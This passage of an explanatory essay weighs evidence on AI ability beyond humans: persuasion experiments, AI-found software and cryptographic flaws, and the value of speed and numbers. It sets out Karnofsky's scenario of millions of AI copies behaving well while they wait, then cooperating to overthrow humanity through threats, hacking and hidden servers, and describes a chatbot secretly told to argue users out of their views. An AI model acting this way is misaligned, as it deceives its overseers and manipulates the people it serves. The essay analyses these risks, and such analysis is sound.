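|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
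| AI systems | – | About 12.9 |

The human experts had good reasons to try hard and time to prepare. The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations.

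The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with an AI average of 13.9 points in those experiments.

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point on average, which could easily be chance. Go professionals did improve after engines overtook them, but they had years to study the engines' moves, so eight hours is a weak test of how much debaters could learn.

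In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

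The format suited the AI persuaders. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants and could use only text. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated answers, and the humans could not start typing until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that the result may not hold face to face or against someone the listener already trusts.

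An older model did not have this lead. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters gave the model the win in 51.2% of them. Judging a debate as an observer isn't the same as being persuaded by it, but the result suggests that AI was about level with skilled people not long before it passed them.

### Better arguments or more of them?

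The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI limited to about the debaters' message length and speed. This version was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders came from how much it could write.

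The researchers think the AI gains from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims that someone could check, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. If the difference between the two versions of the AI is typical, then

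gain from doubling the number of claims = 4.2/log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points,

where 4.2 is the number of points that the AI lost when it was slowed down. Going from 37 claims to 74 would then add only another 2.6 points, and a reader might not get through them all. This is the same kind of diminishing return that chess engines get from computing power.

Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as that and was no more persuasive, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The debaters must have been doing something else well, such as choosing better claims or answering the other person's doubts.

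Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A persuader who doesn't care about accuracy can therefore make more claims with little penalty, at least when the listener has no time to check them.

Developers can also make models more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 language models of very different sizes. The conversations moved people's views by about ten points on average, 41% to 52% more than a single written message did. Larger models were more persuasive, but additional training for persuasion made more difference than size. Telling models to pack their answers with facts also helped, while tailoring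 arguments to a person's background and opinions did little.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models did best. Since some models were more persuasive than others, most of them can't have been at the limit, and nothing suggests that the best one was.

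Even the unrestricted AI left many people unconvinced. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The experiments can't show whether the rest were impossible to persuade in 14 minutes or whether a better persuader might have won over many of them.

### Getting people to listen

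Participants in these experiments were paid to sit through a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and 3,160 American voters used it for at least four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

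If support for a payment of $1,500 a month is counted as a vote, the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the result by about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden persuasion had a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. This is only part of the explanation, because the researchers estimate that even people who did receive the arguments moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about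 basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Longer arguments would have been easier to notice, and even the short ones made users rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and feel less inclined to keep using it.

One cautious instruction achieved little in the experiment, but the experiment did not measure the most that a covert persuader could achieve. Velez and colleagues note that a company could train a model specifically to persuade. They also note that they chose an issue on which people's views should be easy to change. Even open persuasion has less effect on more familiar choices. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100.

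Political campaigns have had trouble starting conversations at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, of whom 1.7% replied. Suppose that every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income. The vote among the people the campaign texted would still have shifted by only

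0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points.

Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements differ from conversations and many other things influence voters. Simon also thinks it is difficult to get people's attention, and even harder to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate that a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the difference in cost between running a chatbot and paying a canvasser.

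The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. There was no detectable effect on the donors' behaviour after four and a half months. Nobody has tested whether repeated open conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

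Getting the target's attention is much less of an obstacle when the target already talks to the AI system all day. An election campaign has to reach millions of people who would rather do something else, but an engineer who supervises an AI system, or an official who relies on one for advice, reads what it writes as part of the job. The failure of mass persuasion in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about cases like these.

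### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. None of these experiments tests that directly. Participants who changed their minds about a policy lost nothing by doing so, and those who gave away part of a £1 bonus lost very little and may have been glad to help.

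There may be less room here, because people are more careful when they have something to lose, and they can ask a friend or refuse to answer. If whether someone gives in depends largely on chance or mood, irreducible error would limit every persuader, as it limits forecasters. But human fraudsters do persuade some people to hand over their savings, so the limit on performance is well above zero, and nobody has shown that fraudsters are close to that limit.

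Fraudsters make a harmful choice look like a good one, usually with false information, and rarely ask people to knowingly act against their own interests. The participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims, and the AI could produce more claims than any human. That makes the prediction look doubtful, though people may check claims more carefully when their own money is at stake. A direct test would be hard to run ethically, because the researchers would have to try to harm the participants or convincingly pretend to.

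### What experts had missed in software

Intruders can only use flaws that exist, so the software itself limits how well anyone can attack it. Programmers and security experts have reviewed the most important programs for decades. If they had found nearly all the flaws, a new searcher would have found few more.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), noted that some of the flaws had survived for many years in heavily tested software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May.

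Epoch AI separates the ability to find a flaw from the ability to turn it into a working attack. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of the second ability, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It found the improvement in finding flaws harder to judge, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had offered selected organisations up to $100 million worth of free use to secure their software.

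This doubt matters for judging Mythos, but much less for judging how much room there is above human ability. Whichever model found the flaws, human experts had missed them, though people might have found some of them with a bigger budget. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers and said it had not found any entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that AI models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission, in less than three weeks. As in persuasion, much of the room above human ability seems to come from how much work the models can do.

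The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a different experience with Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Few flaws may remain, or the model may be unable to detect the ones that do. If a later model found many more, that would show the second explanation was right. For now, curl is the best sign that repeated searching can bring a program close to having few flaws left to find.

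Attacking a whole organisation takes more than finding a flaw. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded completely in three of ten attempts at one simulation, and no earlier model had succeeded at all. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

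### Why finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Defenders can run the same search on their own software, and they have some advantages. They have the source code, they can look for flaws before they release a program, and fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* describes how Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in Firefox that Mozilla then fixed. For a small program, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

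The attacker's advantage is that one remaining flaw may be enough. Suppose a program has N flaws, the defender has fixed a fraction q of them, and an attacker has a chance p of finding any particular flaw. If the searches are independent,

chance that the attacker finds nothing to use = (1 − p(1 − q))^N.

If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, a defender with a 90% chance of fixing each one keeps the attacker out only 37% of the time. If the defender's chance is 99%, that rises to 90%. Fixing the last few per cent therefore helps a defender a lot, and human reviewers had left much of that work undone. These figures assume that the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first and fixes what turns up.

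Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it because much of the work still depends on people. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers to do this. Millions of users then have to install the repair, and some run old hospital equipment or factory machines that they can't easily switch off.

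AI can shorten some of these steps. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is, which saves maintainers time. Epoch AI still expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into working attacks, but many of the security tests used to compare them didn't show how much better, because scores were already close to the maximum. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. They argue that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of these tests, yet caused no catastrophe when it launched.

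### Can cryptographers leave attackers no room?

Cryptographers try to design systems that no attacker can break, however clever. They can do this perfectly in one case, when two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once. An eavesdropper then learns nothing about the message except its length, because every possible message of that length fits what was sent equally well, and a cleverer codebreaker could do no better. Such long keys are impractical for most purposes, so the internet relies on shorter ones and on mathematical problems that seem to be hard.

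Nobody has proved that those problems are hard. Cryptographers usually prove only that breaking a system would require solving a particular problem, and they trust that the problem is hard because experts have tried for years to solve it and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe it as best practice for systems to "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Until recently, people made nearly all those attempts, so the failures showed only that the problems were beyond human codebreakers.

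Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks against a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and against HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Neither attack affected a system in use. According to CyberScoop, the HAWK attack halved the scheme's effective key strength, so its keys would have to be twice as long to give the same protection. Cryptographers count strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 256 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2^256 steps to 2^128, which is still far more than any computer can do.

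On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in a grid is easy for someone with a secret key and seems very hard for everyone else, even with a quantum computer. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that some lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems built on them faster. The best practical attacks don't use this structure.

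One of the four papers shows that it can help a great deal. The paper describes a method for quantum computers whose running time grows roughly like n^(log n) for a structured lattice with components of size n. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises n^(log n) from 2^100 to 2^121, while an exponential method that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048. The new method is therefore far faster than an exponential one for large enough lattices.

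The constants matter a great deal in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest version of the current US standards with the new method would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, vastly more than the older attacks need. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, which the new method handles poorly. The group, a new panel of 21 experts, expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether any improvement will threaten systems in use.

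The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A strong AI's failure to break a system is better evidence of security than another decade of human failure, though not proof, because AI has now solved several problems that people had failed to solve for much longer.

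There can also be hidden room in an assumption that cryptographers had thought safe. OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief that some problems take time that grows exponentially with their size. Other researchers already use that result in attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, although the gain so far is slight.

The weaknesses with the most immediate consequences are secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found flaws in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They say the flaws are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Human codebreakers, or at least those who publish their work, had missed the flaws for as long as the affected systems had been in use.

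As with software, replacing the old systems will take much longer than finding the flaws did. The two companies had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They have not published their methods, so outsiders can't judge how much better the new attacks are than the best human ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI companies to also report the systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Those failures would help show where attackers may be near the limit, since a list of broken systems only shows where they had room to improve.

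## What do speed and numbers add when answers cannot get better?

A machine can outperform people without thinking any better than they do, by working faster or covering more material. When researchers slowed a persuasive AI system to the pace of champion debaters, its lead disappeared. AI systems also found many software flaws partly because they could search more code than people had time to read.

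In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to surpass humans. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present system. A quality superintelligence thinks so much better than people that it can do intellectual work they can't do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, compares the difference between quality superintelligence and humans to the difference between humans and other animals.

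Speed can matter even when nobody can improve on the answer. Suppose two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The slow way to work out how far the fly travels is to add up the legs of its journey, each a fifth as long as the one before:

12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 12 × 5/4 = 15 miles.

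A fast enough thinker doesn't need the clever method. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, retells a story in which John von Neumann was asked how far a fly travels as it flies back and forth between two approaching cyclists until they meet. The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so a fly moving at 15 miles per hour covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered immediately, and the questioner assumed he knew the trick, but he said he had summed the series of the fly's trips.

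Extra thinkers cannot fully replace a faster one. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Extra people help most when a job divides into parts they can do at the same time.

### Forecasts for eight dollars

The best forecasting bots are about as accurate as the best human forecasters, so forecasting shows what speed and numbers add by themselves. In 2026 Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's forecasting system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

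Their agreement suggests that the main difference is the price, though it doesn't show that any of them is right. Alexander thinks a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. For $20,000, a charity could buy 2,500 of the $8 forecasts and check every project it considers instead of just one. This helps only if people use the forecasts, and Alexander is pessimistic about that. He often sees people who build or invest in AI systems post false claims that those systems would have corrected.

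Breadth can also make money. One founder told Alexander that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, though founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. He thinks such profits are possible without superhuman accuracy. A person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet, and the price corrects after a few thousand dollars of bets. A bot can do this work in hundreds of markets every week.

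To see how much this matters, suppose that a person and a bot both win 51.5% of their even-money bets and stake $2,000 each time. Each bet earns $60 on average. A person who makes 250 bets a year earns about $15,000, while a bot that makes 300 a week earns about $936,000. The bot's profits are also much more reliable. For n independent bets,

average profit/standard deviation of profit ≈ 0.03 × √n.

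This ratio is about 0.5 for the person, who would lose money in roughly one year out of three. It is about 3.7 for the bot, which would lose money in roughly one year out of 10,000. Real bets are less independent than this calculation assumes, because one piece of news can affect many markets at once.

Such gains run out. When Alexander asked the first founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the founder said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people's bots were competing for the rest.

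### The search for an enzyme

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that about 950 of the company's AI agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a group of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The group has a layout similar to that of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic says the agents made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

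If every agent worked the whole time, the search took 950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours. That is about ten years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year, assuming an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had studied the enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He had worked on the enzymes for four years, and his team had often used Claude and given it important findings. He suspected that the discovery had drawn on this work, but he did not allege deliberate copying (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its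 biology team could not read them.

If the two findings match, people could find these enzymes, so the search is not evidence that Claude thinks better than biologists. It could be strong evidence of an advantage in speed, but only if the agents worked independently. If people told them where to look, or if Claude had learned from Mestre's team, the 21 hours leave out part of the work. Mestre's four years are not a fair comparison either, because his team was studying the enzymes, not just looking for them.

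Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that their usefulness is unclear. Finding out requires experiments, and human scientists do all the work in Anthropic's laboratory, according to *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

### How much time can faster thinking save?

Suppose that thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, and that the rest goes on things that thinking can't hurry, such as waiting for cells to grow. If thinking becomes k times faster, then

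speed-up of the whole project = 1/(1 − s + s/k).

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero. Even infinitely fast thinking can therefore speed the project up by at most

1/(1 − s).

If thinking takes half of a task's time, faster thinking can speed up the task by at most 1/(1 − 0.5), or twofold. If it takes nine-tenths, the limit is 1/(1 − 0.9), or tenfold. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run with extra processors.

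| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is ten times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Drug development is near the top of the table. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of laboratory work and trials on patients. Instant thinking would cut the total from ten years to eight. A trial that checks whether patients are still healthy after three years takes at least three years, however clever its designers are.

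AI is already speeding up the thinking involved in drug research. Many modern drugs work by attaching tightly to a target in the body. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that protein engineers have historically needed months to design a protein that attaches to a given target, while Claude models did this kind of work in a 48-hour session. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes another test, in which Claude took about 20 minutes to interpret a set of laboratory files and put a compound's purity at 96.4%. The laboratory's own figure was 96.33%, so there was almost nothing to gain except time. But if design took six months of a ten-year project, cutting it to two days would bring the drug to patients only about 5% sooner.

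The formula applies to one project at a time, so it leaves out how numbers can help when many projects run at once. Suppose each candidate drug has a 10% chance of passing eight years of trials. A company that tests one after another needs ten attempts on average, or 80 years. A company that tests 20 at once has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one success in the first eight years. More thinkers could supply the 20 candidates, but not the volunteers or the money for 20 trials.

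Software is further down the table, because programmers spend most of their time thinking and writing, and a computer can run many of the tests in minutes. If thinking takes 90% of a ten-month project, a fast enough machine could finish it in a month, and only shorter waits could speed it up further. Thinking takes a smaller share of the time for a hospital's new records system, since staff have to learn it and managers have to approve it.

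AI research combines thinking with experiments, and *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent system would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at this research. By the formula, speed alone could give a threefold gain if thinking took two-thirds of the time. For a thousandfold gain, thinking would have to take 99.9% of the time, which is implausible when researchers have to wait for training runs. A gain that large would depend on better ideas that made most of the experiments unnecessary, which would require room above human ability in the quality of thinking.

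A small gain in speed can still decide a race. If two companies are competing for the same patent and one takes eight years while the other takes ten, the slower one may get nothing.

### Do more thinkers keep helping?

*Intermediate Superintelligence* asks what a million copies of Einstein could do on a single project. They would achieve more than one Einstein would, but eventually most of them would be doing routine work or waiting for experimental results.

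The history of science gives some idea of how quickly the benefit of extra thinkers declines. PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about the same factor, which would mean that the extra people had added almost nothing. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't read most of what others publish and funders can't tell which work deserves money.

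Other commenters replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, needed little more than a flake of graphene with a few wires attached. Within years, a publishable experiment could require two perfectly clean sheets with another material between them and wires in exact positions. If discoveries keep getting harder, progress can stay steady even if every extra scientist helps. The commenter doubted that science would keep its present pace with only as many scientists as it had in the 1700s.

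Which explanation is right matters for AI, because a large group of AI systems might avoid many organisational problems. *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that they could share memories directly, and that a team waiting for its only expert could copy that expert. These advantages might make AI systems several times more productive than equally intelligent people, but they would not make the remaining discoveries any easier.

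### Could numbers alone defeat humanity?

Narayanan and Kapoor think speed rarely decides outcomes outside games and a few similar tasks. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws have to change before people can make full use of it. A writer on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, calls this process "human-bound" and adds that buying more chips cannot speed it up.

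Narayanan reports in slides for the World Bank that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the gain was small mainly because people used AI so little. The figures come from the early years of chatbots, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own, so they are weak evidence of how fast adoption is now.

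Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were cleverer than a person. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, interviewed him about this view. His argument starts from the fact that it takes far more computing power to train a model than to run it. He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do by working remotely. In his example, training it takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run

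10^30/10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, which nobody knows. If each needed 100 times as much, there would be three million copies, roughly the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. A company might also have spent its whole budget on training, leaving nothing to run copies. Karnofsky replies that investors who paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked.

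He then supposes that the copies cooperate to overthrow humanity. They could recruit people with money or threats, break into computers, and rent servers through human allies so that nobody knew what to switch off. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to defeat civilisation using only the internet. Most of the copies could behave well for years while they waited for a good opportunity, like people planning a revolution.

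Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that speed rarely improves a doctor's diagnosis or a judge's verdict, and Karnofsky could still be right about a conflict, because they are describing performance on individual tasks and he is describing the total work one side can do. They do disagree about the conditions in which a conflict would take place.

Karnofsky expects companies to put AI systems in charge of much of the economy, and perhaps of robots and military drones, because it is profitable. So by the time of a conflict, people would already have removed many of the delays that limit a fast thinker. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slow to hand over such control, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Experience so far varies by field. Prediction markets accept bots' orders within seconds, while drug regulators still wait years for trial results.

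They also make different assumptions about whose side the AI systems would be on. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI tools. If those tools keep working for them, people have speed and numbers too, and AI's advantage could cancel out. Karnofsky assumes the tools would join the AI systems opposing people. He says it isn't clear whether AI systems would share goals, but thinks they reasonably likely would if developers train them all in similar ways. Bostrom lists shared goals among the possible benefits of copying a digital mind. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than 300 million people, but rival companies' models might not cooperate at all.

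## Would humans be at a serious disadvantage against a superintelligent system?

Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades without threatening to take over the world, as the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Room above human ability is therefore not enough to show that humans would be at a serious disadvantage, meaning that they would probably lose a conflict that both sides tried to win. The full argument needs five premises:

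1. On many tasks, the best possible performance is far above the best human performance.
2. These tasks include the ones that decide conflicts, such as designing weapons, breaking into computers and persuading people.
3. AI systems will come to perform far better than the best humans on those tasks.
4. People who use AI tools will not keep pace.
5. The difference in skill will outweigh the money, weapons, legal authority and numbers that humans start with.

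Most of the first three premises follow from the definition of a superintelligent system. Someone who thinks there is little room above human ability should therefore doubt that such a system can exist, rather than expect humans to compete with one. Even if one did exist, people with good tools might keep up with it, or their resources might matter more than its skill.

An argument with five steps can be weaker than it looks, because if each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33% (0.8^5). But the conclusion could be true even if some premises were false. For example, Holden Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of cooperating AI copies doesn't require any of them to think better than a person.

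### Does AI have to be better at everything?

MIRI expects AI to surpass humans quickly in every important skill because it has already done so in many. AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human. MIRI thinks it would be "incredibly strange" if this pattern failed only for the skills in which AI had yet to match the best people, such as original science and engineering.

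*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the example of predicting a protein's shape, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier predictions also came from computer programs, so AlphaFold improved on what people could do with tools. But the best forecasting bots have only matched professional forecasters, and AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters only because they could write more.

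These exceptions matter less if a few skills are enough to put humans at a serious disadvantage. An attacker who could break into most of the world's computers might not need to forecast elections better than people do. But success in one area would have to lead to control in others. A system that emptied every bank account would still not command an army, and governments could cancel the transfers.

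*The Power of Intelligence* examines the assumption that a superintelligent system's power would be practically unbounded. It considers a mind with as much memory and computing power as anyone likes, limited only by the laws of physics. If even that mind can't do something, no real AI system can. This is a good way to find impossible tasks, but it can't show that humans are safe, because an opponent only has to outperform them.

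### Where does human power come from?

Grace thinks introductions to AI risk often misidentify the source of human power when they argue that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent would therefore dominate humans. In her example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, a person of average intelligence in the United States today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from what millions of people have learned and passed on, and from banks and communications that let strangers cooperate.

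On this view, a single AI system as clever as a person would have almost no power. One twice as clever as anyone else could only earn a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that was twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. Grace thinks anyone who expects an AI system slightly cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a project of that size is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

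Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more discoveries, not because he was cleverer. They estimate that the scientific revolution led the world economy to grow 10,000-fold, although human brains had not improved since people were hunter-gatherers.

But AI systems can learn from the same discoveries. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and that developers will train future AI systems on about a trillion. A worker would need about 500,000 years to take in that much. Some knowledge isn't in any text, because people pick it up by copying one another or because it is built into a factory's machines. Grace thinks AI systems could probably learn much of this too if people gave them the same opportunities.

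She also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. If so, they would be in a stronger position than we would expect from comparing individual intelligence. Her objection would then be a good answer to the fear that one isolated system will outwit the world, but not to the fear of a large group of systems that share everything they learn.

Grace also mentions an exception that has become more important since she wrote in 2022. Some problems are so hard that no person can solve them, and adding more people doesn't help. The first AI system to solve one may be only slightly better than the best human, but it will have done something that all of humanity couldn't. The open math problems that AI solved in 2026 may be examples, though mathematicians might have solved some of them with more time. If a new weapon or a way to break a code depended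 on one very difficult idea, 100,000 people of ordinary ability might not be able to replace one slightly better thinker.

### Do the clever usually win?

Grace finds many cases in which the more intelligent side did not take control. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not control them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

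The elephants are weak evidence because they have nothing to gain from ruling gnats. Barak and Edelman offer better evidence about people, using the results of tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army and the men's later occupations and earnings.

| Occupation | Average test score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings in kronor |
|---|---|---|
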